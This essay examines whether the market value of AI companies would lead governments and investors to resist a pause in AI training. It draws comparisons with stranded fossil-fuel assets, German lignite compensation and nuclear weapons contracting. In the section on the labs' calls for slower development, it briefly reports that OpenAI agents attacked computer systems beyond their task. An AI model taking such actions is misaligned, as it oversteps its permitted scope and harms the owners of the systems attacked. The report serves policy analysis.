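AI wealth can discourage governments from restricting AI even if no company lobbies them. In late 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government might need to guarantee loans for AI investment. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Storm treats Sacks's remarks as support for Friar's idea, although Sacks later said he still opposed bailing out individual AI companies.

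A government that shares Sacks's fear would hesitate to impose a pause even if no shareholder objected. The fear has some basis. If a pause halved the $795 billion that Bank of America expected the hyperscalers to spend in 2026, the cut would equal about 1.3% of US economic output. A loss of that size could cause a recession in a year of slow growth, though the actual loss to the US would be smaller because the hyperscalers build some of their data centres abroad and import many of their chips.

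Households might also spend less after their shares fell. Economists often estimate that spending falls by two to four cents for each dollar of lost wealth. At three cents, a $20 trillion loss, McCluskey's figure, would reduce spending by about $600 billion a year, or nearly 2% of US output. That estimate is probably too high, because foreigners own some of the shares and prices would partly recover, but even a drop half that size would worry a president before an election.

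Trump appealed to retirement savings more directly. After AI shares plunged on 5 November 2026, he told Americans in a post that their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many employers offer, had shrunk because of the Democrats. 凤凰网's *超级AI禁令吓崩全球科技，一场选举打翻AI牛市* (2026) ("Superintelligence ban terrifies global tech as an election ends the AI bull market") gives the post in Chinese translation. The message was simple enough to reach people who had never heard of the bills in Congress, but the S&P 500 recovered most of the loss within a week. If a pause kept prices down for a year, opponents could use the argument for much longer.

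It is hard to tell how much such messages change voters' minds. Voters backed almost all the local limits on data centres two days before the big fall, so those votes do not show what people would choose after losing money. Trump had also opposed restraint before the elections for other reasons, and he might oppose a pause just as firmly whatever AI companies were worth. The News International reports that in September he called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about.

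Financial regulators have a more limited reason to object. If lenders might fail, regulators will want any restriction to be phased in, with time for borrowers to renegotiate their contracts. That is an argument for a slower or better-prepared pause, but companies that oppose any pause could use it too.

### The labs' calls for slower development

Having wealth at stake does not reliably lead people to oppose restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

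Amodei did ask for one in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including some unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

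1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would do the same. Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*,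 2026).

None of this amounts to support for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

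If pacing delayed all of Anthropic's profits by two years, the company would lose about 17% of its offer value, compared with between 54% and 84% in the earlier calculations for a pause followed by slower growth. The lab leaders have therefore accepted pacing, the much cheaper form of restraint, and at least Amodei has rejected a pause.

### Why the labs want their rivals to slow down too

A lab that slows down alone can lose much more than one that slows down with everyone else. Suppose two labs each expect a profit of $100 billion. If both slow down, each earns $90 billion. If only one does, it loses customers to its rival and earns $40 billion, while the rival earns $130 billion. Each lab might give up $10 billion to make AI safer, but it would be much less willing to give up $60 billion, especially as the rival would still build the dangerous model.

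Anthropic follows this reasoning in its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from the document that the company will accept outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its computing contracts make slowing down alone riskier. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, so losing customers to a faster rival could threaten its survival as well as its share price.

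Competition law makes a joint slowdown difficult. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even joint safety testing and information sharing could attract an investigation. Constantin reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. A binding law would avoid the problem, because each lab would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

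China is the other obstacle. Amodei thinks a slowdown should preserve the American lead, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American models and the algorithms they could steal would be less advanced. If that is right, the United States could safely start slowing down before China agrees to. But Chinese labs could still narrow the gap, so American shareholders would have reason to object even if the policy made the world safer.

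### Sincerity and self-interest

Amodei said in February that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest", according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, disagrees. It argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that limits on open models would drive out smaller competitors and push their customers towards companies like Anthropic.

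Some of Anthropic's choices have clearly cost it money. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This suggests that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles before revenue, though the dispute was about how customers use AI rather than how fast labs improve it.

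Evidence about the pace of development is more mixed. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay may have made the world safer, but it also protected Anthropic's most valuable property. The company's warnings to investors about human extinction are weak evidence of sincerity, since companies routinely list every serious risk in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company, so its prospectus understates how much it would sacrifice for safety.

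Self-interest does not explain everything the labs have proposed. Companies that only wanted to keep out competitors could have asked for expensive tests without asking for limits on their own progress. Amodei's second essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Such a limit would therefore restrict the company just as its strategy was starting to work.

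But a limit on everyone could also preserve the leaders' advantage. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also favour the solution that harms his company least. Because the same proposal can reduce risk and protect incumbents, we can't tell from someone's support for it which motive is stronger.

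Congress could provide a better test if it takes up a speed limit in 2027. The labs would then have to say which limit they would accept, how soon it should start and whether it should apply even if China refuses to join. A lab would risk a large part of its market value by supporting a strict limit that started soon and applied without China, but very little by supporting only audits and outside evaluators.

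## The carbon-bubble argument and how it has fared

Owners of coal, oil and gas have faced the threat of restrictions for much longer than owners of AI companies, so their experience may show how such a threat affects share prices and politics. In 2011 analysts warned that the world could safely burn only a fifth of its fossil-fuel reserves, and that shares in the companies that owned those reserves were badly overpriced. Many American coal companies went bankrupt within five years, but mainly because gas became cheap. The big oil companies survived, largely because governments never enforced the limit.

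### Carbon Tracker's arithmetic

The term "carbon bubble" comes from *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), the first report by Carbon Tracker, a research group that studies how financial markets value fossil fuels. The argument starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level. The Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, had calculated a budget of 886 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for 2000 to 2050, which would leave a 20% chance of more than 2°C of warming. By 2011 the world had emitted 321 gigatonnes of that, so 565 remained. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas (deposits that their owners are 90% certain to extract) would release 2,795 gigatonnes.

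unburnable share = 1 − (565 ÷ 2,795) = 80%

Governments and unlisted companies own most of these reserves. The 200 largest listed owners, worth $7.42 trillion in February 2011, held enough to release 745 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. If every owner could burn a fifth of its reserves, those 200 companies could release only 149 gigatonnes.

Carbon Tracker connected the tonnes with share prices by citing an analysis by McKinsey and the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, which found that more than half of an oil and gas company's value came from cash it would earn more than ten years in the future. Shell's experience in 2004 also suggested that reserves mattered to investors. When the company cut its stated reserves by about 20%, its shares fell 10% in a week, although investors may also have sold because they no longer trusted its figures.

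The calculation treats every tonne alike, but companies sell their most accessible reserves first, and investors value early sales more. Suppose a company has 12 years of reserves and can never sell the last third. With constant yearly profits and a required return of 10%, the reserves lose 22% of their value, not 33%. In 2011 Shell had 11.5 years of proven reserves at its rate of production at the time, and BP had about 13. Carbon Tracker expected the world to use up the remaining budget in about 16 years if emissions kept growing as forecast. Both companies could therefore have sold all their proven reserves before the budget ran out.

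Oil companies' share prices depended partly on oil they had not yet proven, so these companies resemble AI companies more than the word "reserves" suggests. But BP already knew of another 35 years' worth of possible reserves, whereas nobody knows whether the AI labs can build the products that would justify the labs' valuations. The reverse valuation of Anthropic assumed that owners receive nothing for ten years, so all of the value comes from the eleventh year onwards.

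A carbon budget forbids fossil-fuel companies to use most of the reserves they already own, whereas a pause at today's level of capability would leave every existing AI model legal. Most of the loss from a pause would therefore be in the value investors place on future growth, with some from idle training equipment.

A capability limit is also harder to define than a carbon budget. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so analysts can add up reserves and compare the total with the budget. AI capability has no such unit. One model may be much better than another at writing code but no better at biology. A limit on the computing power used in training would miss gains from better algorithms. Only a cap on total computing power would allow a similar calculation. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, so a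 worldwide cap at 15 million would strand a quarter of them.

### Later estimates

Even a carbon budget depends on how much risk people will accept. McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, used a budget of about 1,100 gigatonnes for 2011 to 2050, nearly twice Carbon Tracker's. Their budget gives at least a 50% chance of staying below 2°C, compared with 80% for Carbon Tracker's. They applied it to a model of the world's energy system that includes the size, type and location of each region's deposits. In the model, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80% of coal reserves stay in the ground until 2050.

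Capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground makes only a modest difference in the model. The technology is expensive, arrives late and can expand only at a limited rate, according to an explanation quoted in Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal*.

The table applies these global shares to the reserves of Carbon Tracker's 200 companies, in gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. It is only a rough guide, because the shares vary by region.

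| Fuel | Listed companies' reserves | Share left unused | Amount left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 389 | 80% | 311 |
| Oil | 319 | 33% | 106 |
| Gas | 37 | 50% | 19 |
| Total | 745 | 59% | 436 |

Coal makes up more than 70% of the reserves the companies could not burn. Oil and gas companies would lose the use of only about 35% of their reserves, and some would lose much less. *Science and the stock market* (Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) used the regional figures to estimate that 17% of ExxonMobil's proven oil reserves were unburnable.

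*Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much owners of fossil fuel assets would lose if investors expected the fuel demand forecast by the International Energy Agency, but governments adopted policies that gave a 75% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The loss would be about $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion in present value at a 10% discount rate.

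Some of that loss would happen without any new policy. When Mercure and colleagues replaced the agency's forecast with their own, which extends existing trends in solar power, electric cars and energy efficiency, the loss from climate policy fell to $9 trillion ($3 trillion in present value). The other $3 trillion, before discounting, would come from technology that was already spreading. The effect on world output was less than 1% either way, because countries that import fuel would gain much of what exporters lost.

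Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, asked who would bear the losses. They estimated that if investors suddenly came to believe that the European Union and East Asia would keep their net-zero promises, oil and gas profits over the next 15 years would be worth $1.4 trillion less, discounted at 6%. The estimate is lower than Mercure's partly because it leaves out coal.

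Semieniuk and colleagues traced this loss from 43,439 oil and gas production sites through a network of 1.8 million companies. Only 39% of it arose at sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but 55.5% fell on owners there. Governments bore 34% of the total, mainly through state oil companies outside the OECD. Pension funds directly owned at least $90 billion of the losses. At 239 companies, the losses exceeded the shareholders' whole stake, so lenders were at risk too.

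Nvidia alone lost about $2.7 trillion of market value between early October and 20 November 2026, nearly twice the loss that Semieniuk and colleagues estimated for the world's oil and gas producers. AI wealth belongs mostly to private investors. Few governments depend on dividends from a state-owned frontier lab, so restraint in AI avoids one obstacle that climate policy faces.

### What happened to coal and oil shares

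Carbon Tracker's forecast of how fast the world would use its carbon budget was close. Fossil fuels have released roughly 34 to 38 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year since 2011, enough to have used up the 565-gigatonne budget by now. Companies went on selling coal, oil and gas because no government had turned the budget into a binding limit.

American coal shares collapsed anyway. Peabody Energy, the largest American coal company, was worth about $20 billion in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2016. Four other companies on Carbon Tracker's list, Patriot Coal, Walter Energy, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal, had already gone bankrupt. New drilling methods had made gas cheap, and power companies switched to it. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about 42% in 2011 to about 15% in 2024. Several of the companies had also borrowed heavily to buy rivals when coal prices were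 high. Air-pollution rules added to their costs, but a global carbon limit played no part. World coal use reached new records in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Oil shares did poorly but did not collapse. ExxonMobil's share price fell below $35 in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for fuel, and passed $100 in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. Between early 2011 and the end of 2022, the share price rose by roughly a third, while the S&P 500 nearly tripled.

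Coal companies lost far more than oil companies, as McGlade and Ekins's figures would predict, but mostly because of a cheaper competitor rather than limits on carbon. Their low share prices in 2016 therefore did not show that the carbon bubble had burst. AI companies face the same danger, because a lasting gain in efficiency, like the one investors feared during the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025, could strand more equipment than a law would.

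Investors who ignored Carbon Tracker have so far been right that governments would not strictly limit fossil fuels. Investors in AI may be making a similar bet that governments will not pause training. But voters might accept a training pause more readily, because they would keep the AI they already use, while a limit on fossil fuels raises energy costs for almost everyone.

### Whether investors priced in the risk

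The scientific paper behind Carbon Tracker's budget appeared in *Nature* in April 2009. In an event study of the 63 largest American oil and gas companies, Griffin and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 1.5% to 2% over the three days around publication, after adjusting for the market and the price of oil. Newspapers began covering the subject in 2012 and 2013 and published hundreds of stories about it, but the average share-price reaction over the three days around each story was only −0.02%.

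Griffin and colleagues cite an analysis that put 40% to 60% of the largest energy companies' market value at risk. If investors believed the middle of that range, a fall of 2% would mean they had raised their estimate of the chance of a strict limit by four percentage points. The result is less solid than it would be with 63 unrelated companies, because all 63 are in the same industry and any other news about oil and gas during those three days would have moved them together. The study effectively has one observation of the market's response to the *Nature* paper, and many of its response to the later stories.

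Investors may also have adjusted gradually. According to *Carbon Stock Devaluation*, companies in high-emission and low-emission industries had similar valuations before 2011. By 2018, high-emission companies were valued lower by about two times book value (the assets in a company's accounts minus its debts), when the average company was valued at about four times book value.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that American companies with higher emissions earned their shareholders higher returns, which other known risks could not explain. We should expect this if investors worry that climate policy will hurt these companies, because worried investors pay less for the shares. A share that pays $10 a year forever costs $125 when investors require an 8% return and $100 when they require 10%. Those who buy at the lower price earn more as long as the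 policy does not arrive.

These studies suggest that investors priced in some carbon risk, slowly and without a crash. If they treat AI the same way, share prices could already reflect part of the cost of a pause before Congress votes on one, and the price reaction to the vote would understate the total cost.

### What investors expected in Germany

A share price can also stay steady because investors expect the government to compensate the company. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, tested this with a German plan to reduce the burning of lignite, an especially polluting coal. They tracked the shares of RWE, E.ON and EnBW, the three listed companies that ran lignite plants, as the plan changed during 2015.

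The government first proposed charging power plants more than 20 years old up to €20 for each tonne of emissions above a set allowance. After protests from industry and trade unions, it decided instead to pay companies to move 2.7 gigawatts of lignite plants, 13% of the country's total, into reserve. Lawyers then questioned whether the payments would break European Union rules on state aid. The table shows what Sen and von Schickfus's model implied for RWE, which had the most to lose.

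| News in 2015 | Effect on RWE's yearly profit | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Levy proposed, March to May | −18% | No clear reaction |
| Paid reserve replaces levy, May to July | −5% without payment, slightly above zero with it | No clear reaction |
| Payment may be illegal, July to September | Unpaid closure or a levy becomes more likely | Fell |

Sen and von Schickfus conclude that investors had expected compensation all along, because the shares moved only when the compensation came into doubt. If investors had expected no policy at all, the shares should have fallen when the government proposed the levy. If they had expected to bear the loss themselves, the shares should have risen when the government offered €1.61 billion.

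Investors might also have ignored the levy because they thought parliament would reject it. Activity in the market for electricity contracts suggests that the proposal did surprise traders, but three companies in one country are too few to establish why investors ignored it. Any investors who expected compensation in 2015 turned out to be right. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest and promised the two main lignite operators €4.35 billion. It also compensated the owners of nuclear plants that it closed early.

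If investors expect compensation, the fall in share prices will understate what a policy costs. Suppose a pause would cost a company 50% of its value and investors expect the government to cover half of that. The share price would fall by only 25%, and taxpayers would bear the rest. The fall in chipmakers' shares in September 2026 suggests that investors did not expect compensation, which was reasonable because nobody had proposed to pay for a slowdown.

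### How owners defend threatened assets

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate change as a contest between two groups of owners. One group owns assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants. The other owns assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. A policy that protects one group's assets reduces the value of the other's. Political scientists once treated climate change mainly as a free-riding problem, in which each country hopes that others will cut their emissions.

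An asset's value also gives its owner political power, because owners can spend money on lobbying and politicians avoid harming a large industry even when nobody lobbies them. A successful climate policy therefore makes a stricter one easier to pass, since it shrinks the fossil-fuel companies that would resist it. If the policy fails, those companies remain rich enough to win again.

Colgan and colleagues call the contest existential when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. Such owners fight much harder than those who would only earn less. Selling the asset does not end the fight. When an oil company sells a field under pressure from climate campaigners, the buyer then has the same reason to defend it.

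Applied to AI, the theory predicts that opposition to a pause will grow with the market value of AI companies. It also implies that an early pause would meet weaker resistance than a late one, and that a crash would make a pause easier by weakening its opponents. The last of these is doubtful, because politicians who have just watched a crash may be especially afraid of causing more losses.

A pause would not ruin most owners of AI shares. Microsoft could still sell software and computing power, and Nvidia could still sell replacement chips. The danger is greatest for a frontier lab that has promised to buy far more computing power than it can afford with the revenue from its existing models. Coal-mining towns also resist a move away from coal because their residents fear losing jobs and a way of life. Few towns depend on AI training like this, since a data centre needs few workers once it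 is running.

With AI, the other side of the contest is harder to identify. Coastal homeowners and their insurers hold assets that climate change will damage, so they have a financial reason to organise. AI threatens many people's jobs, but a job is not an asset its holder can use to pay lobbyists. Some companies would gain from a pause, such as software firms that fear new AI products and smaller labs that want to catch up. They might join campaigners who want one for safety reasons.

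Oil companies have sometimes supported mild climate policies. ExxonMobil backed a modest carbon tax, which Colgan and colleagues interpret as a way to forestall stricter rules. Companies may also support a rule that hurts their rivals more. Some critics see the AI labs' support for pacing the same way. In *Existential Politics* (2025), Jessica Green, one of those colleagues, argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero targets all cater to fossil fuel owners. Green wants governments to use tax, finance and trade rules to constrain those owners and create new owners of clean energy, who would then defend climate policy. In AI, the nearest equivalent to these clean energy owners might be companies that test models or secure computer systems, which would profit from strict rules whether or not the models improved.

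### Whether an announced pause would bring a rush to train

Owners can also try to use their assets before a limit arrives. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox in 2008. Suppose an oil producer can make $40 on a barrel today or $70 in ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, $40 today would grow to only $65 by then, so it is better to wait. If the government announces a future tax of $30 on the later profit, waiting brings in only $40, and the producer should sell now. A policy meant to reduce emissions would then increase them for several years.

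Mercure and colleagues model a similar response, in which low-cost producers keep pumping as demand falls and push others out of the market. Semieniuk and colleagues estimate that this gives low-cost producers a windfall in the first year. But most producers cannot pump much faster without drilling more wells, and few investors will pay for a well that may soon have to close. An announced limit can therefore speed up the use of existing fields and slow the search for new ones.

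The temptation would probably be stronger in AI. A company can sell its oil only once, but a lab that finishes a model just before a pause could keep selling it as one of the best on the market until the pause ends. In the earlier example, selling a $10 billion model for two years instead of eight months turned a $2 billion loss into a $14 billion profit. A two-year pause would therefore be worth $16 billion to a lab that finished just in time, which could justify paying a very high price for extra computing power.

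A rush would also be easier, because labs could move chips from inference or experiments to final training runs within days, and a run of 10^26 operations takes a large data centre less than two weeks. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. At the rate of growth since 2022, the world's AI computing capacity would increase sixfold in that time. Companies might order fewer chips if they expected a limit, but the chips they already had would be enough for many training runs.

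Chinese companies have reacted to restrictions in much this way. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, fearing tighter US export controls. They had the same incentive, although they were buying equipment rather than training models.

The labs are already racing, so a deadline might change less than the $16 billion suggests. The main danger is that they would skip safety tests to meet it. Governments could reduce the incentive in several ways:

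- start the limit on the day they announce it
- apply it to every training run that began after the bill was introduced, even if the bill passes much later
- restrict the release of models above the limit, whenever labs trained them.

The last option would work best against a rush for profit, because a lab gains little from a model it cannot sell. But the lab could still use the model to speed up its own research, so regulators would have to restrict internal use too.

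### Compensation

Governments could also pay owners to accept a limit. Semieniuk and colleagues calculate that full compensation for their oil and gas losses would cost most rich countries no more than 1% to 2% of a year's output, but they don't recommend it. The richest tenth of American households would bear about 82% of the country's losses, and those losses would equal only 0.4% of their wealth. Investors who expect a bailout also have less reason to stop funding new oil fields.

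Compensating AI shareholders in full would be far more expensive. In McCluskey's scenario, the loss that remains after a year is $12.7 trillion, about 40% of annual US GDP. Much of the payment would replace profits that companies had only hoped to earn, and if AI shares are overpriced, taxpayers would also be paying for investors' mistakes.

Paying only for idle equipment would cost much less. If a pause idled a quarter of the $795 billion of equipment that the hyperscalers were expected to buy in 2026, the idle equipment would have cost about $200 billion, or 0.6% of American output, and its owners could use or sell some of it for inference. American courts would probably not require even this payment, because they seldom order compensation when a regulation lowers the value of property that its owner can still use profitably.

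A government might pay anyway to win the support of lenders and cloud companies. It would need to exclude equipment ordered after the announcement, because a promise to buy idle chips would otherwise encourage companies to order more. It would also have to convince owners that the offer was final. Colgan and colleagues point out that a polluter who expects a better deal later has a reason to refuse the first one.

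Some economists have suggested that countries buy coal and oil deposits to leave them in the ground. Buying training chips to keep them idle would work less well because, unlike coal deposits, chips can be manufactured. A chipmaker could replace every chip the government bought, and the purchases would raise its profits. A buyout would therefore need a limit on new chips.

### Gradual limits

A slow phase-in lets owners earn back what they have spent. The assets that Mercure and colleagues consider range from shale oil wells, which may last two years, to coal mines, which can last more than fifty. AI chips are near the short end, so a delay of three to five years would protect most of the money invested in existing chips. Germany gave its coal plants up to 18 years to close. Data-centre buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, but they are easier to use for something else.

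Chipmakers would also benefit from a phase-in. In the first section's example, a cloud company with 100 racks of chips cut its yearly orders from 70 racks to 20 when it stopped expanding. If a cap on total computing power instead let it expand by 40 racks in the first year, then by 30, 20, 10 and zero in the following years, its orders would fall gradually to 40, a drop of 43% instead of 71%. Orders would settle higher because the company would have more racks to replace.

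But it would also have twice as much computing power as when the phase-in began. A country that closes its coal plants slowly emits more carbon dioxide in total than one that closes them at once, but its yearly emissions still fall. A gradual limit on AI would allow more of the growth that the pause was meant to prevent, and some supporters of a pause fear that a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

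Governments could avoid part of this problem by treating models and equipment differently. They could stop the training of more capable models immediately, which would prevent a rush, and give companies several years to renegotiate computing contracts, finish half-built data centres and reduce chip orders. This would protect lenders and suppliers from the most sudden losses. It would help shareholders who had paid for growth that depended on better models much less, because the training limit would slow that growth from the start.

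## Why nuclear weapons created little market wealth to defend

Governments have also tried to restrain nuclear weapons, but those limits never threatened much shareholder wealth. The US government owned the plants that made its warheads and was the only customer, so the companies that ran the plants earned modest fees and offered investors little growth. Companies that built missiles, bombers and submarines did have shareholders, and they lobbied hard for their programmes. But over the decades of the arms race, far less market wealth was at stake than AI has created.

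### Plants that the government owned

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the army wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, DuPont insisted on working without profit or patent rights. It accepted a fixed fee of $1, and the government paid all its costs. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked DuPont for profiting from the First World War, and the company did not want to face that criticism again.

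DuPont built the Hanford plant for the government for a fee of one dollar. The plant cost $350 million, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for hydrogen-bomb materials on the same terms, and its president wrote to tell its 122,000 stockholders. The stockholders owned no part of either plant, so they would have lost nothing if the government had closed both.

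Later operators did make a profit. Contractors still run eight government-owned weapons laboratories and plants in the United States, according to GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The government pays the running costs plus a fee, part of which usually depends on performance. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) found that contractors at the Energy Department's sites generally received more than 90% of the performance fees available between 2006 and 2016. Three times they received half or less, after a major accident and failures of safety and security.

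The contractors' fees are small compared with the cost of the work. Honeywell runs the Kansas City plant, which makes the non-nuclear parts of warheads. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024) reports that Honeywell earned a fee of $61.3 million that year, out of a possible $65.3 million. Govly's copy of the federal contract record, *Definitive Contract #DENA0002839*, lists $17.3 billion awarded since July 2015, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. Honeywell's fee was therefore about 4% of the average annual cost.

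Some operators have no shareholders. Two universities and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, run the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. They earned $48.7 million in fiscal 2023, half of it as a fixed fee, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

An operator can also lose its contract while the plant keeps running. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026) reports that in October 2024 a group led by BWX Technologies took over Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles its warheads. Pantex also dismantles old warheads, so a disarmament treaty could keep its operator busy for years.

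### Contract income and growth value

Suppose two companies each expect a profit of $60 million next year, about what Honeywell earned at Kansas City, and investors require a 9% return. One runs a weapons plant for the same fee every year under a ten-year contract. The other sells to anyone who will buy, and investors expect its profit to grow 30% a year for ten years and 3% a year after that.

| | Plant operator | Growing company |
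|---|---|---|
| Profit next year | $60 million | $60 million |
| Value without restraint | $385 million | $6.0 billion |
| Form of restraint | The plant closes | Profit stays at $60 million for ever |
| Value with restraint | Nothing | $667 million |
| Loss | $385 million | $5.3 billion |

The growing company's shareholders lose about 14 times as much as the plant operator's, even though the company keeps all its present profit. Unlike closing a weapons plant, a pause in AI training could cause this kind of loss.

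Having only one customer also limits growth. More people use AI when it gets cheaper, but a government does not order ten times as many warheads when the price falls, and the plant cannot sell them to anyone else. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by ICAN, a coalition that campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that the United States spent $69.2 billion on them in 2025. It also cites an official forecast of $946 billion for the ten years to 2034, a yearly average only about a third higher than the 2025 figure. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 13-fold in ten years to justify the price of its share offering.

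### What lithium shares revealed

Nuclear weapons did make the shares of at least one small company soar. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but the engineers wouldn't tell him. He thought it might be lithium, beryllium, thorium or thallium, so he found their producers in a government yearbook and asked a broker for the companies' share prices. Only shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had shot up. He circulated a paper naming lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it almost at once.

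No copy survives, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with recorded prices. On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out Castle Bravo, its first test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as expected. Lithium Corporation's shares had already risen from $5.13 at the end of December to $8.88 just before the test. They reached $13.13 three weeks after the test and $28.75 by the end of the year. The shares gained 461% in 1954, compared with 61% to 64% for three other metal producers and 43% for the Dow Jones index.

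The evidence is less clear-cut than the story. Alchian remembered the price reaching about $13 in the December before the test, but the records show it did so only in March. The secret was also partly public already. Newhard's own timeline includes a *Wall Street Journal* article of 28 January 1954 that called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb. Demand for lithium in ordinary products such as greases and ceramics was growing too. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) used stricter tests and still supported Alchian's conclusion, though its results depend somewhat on the period used to estimate the shares' normal returns.

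Lithium Corporation's share price clearly included growth value. Newhard's figures imply that the company had about 737,500 shares, which would have been worth $21 million at the end of 1954, or 71 times that year's profit. If investors required a 9% return, growth value made up 84% of the price.

But $21 million was only 6% of Hanford's cost. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse, which also produced nuclear materials, because those materials were too small a part of their business to move their shares much. Lithium Corporation's sales almost quadrupled between 1954 and 1956 and then stopped rising. By about 1961 the government's Atomic Energy Commission was taking more than half of all lithium production, so the industry's prospects depended heavily on one buyer's orders.

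### How defence shares reacted to peace

Companies that built bombers, missiles and submarines were much larger, and investors did sell their shares when peace looked more likely. *War And Peace*, an event study by Shapiro, Switzer and Mastroianni, found that defence shares tended to rise on news of war and fall on news of peace.

Wall Street in the 1950s called such falls "peace scares". One came in the spring of 1953, after Stalin's death, when the Korean War was close to ending. Investors worried about orders for aircraft and other conventional weapons, and they had no reason to expect a limit on nuclear weapons. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 1,436 warheads in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967.

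The best-known nuclear negotiations of the 1980s are poor tests of how much market wealth depended on nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed on a Sunday because Reagan would not accept limits on his missile-defence programme. Monday's share prices could therefore show how investors felt about the failed talks, but not what abolition would have cost.

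In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Dow had fallen by 23% in one day seven weeks earlier, so it would be hard to separate the treaty's effect on share prices from the aftermath of the crash. Any effect was probably small, because the US government had already paid the manufacturers for most of the 846 American missiles that the treaty required it to destroy.

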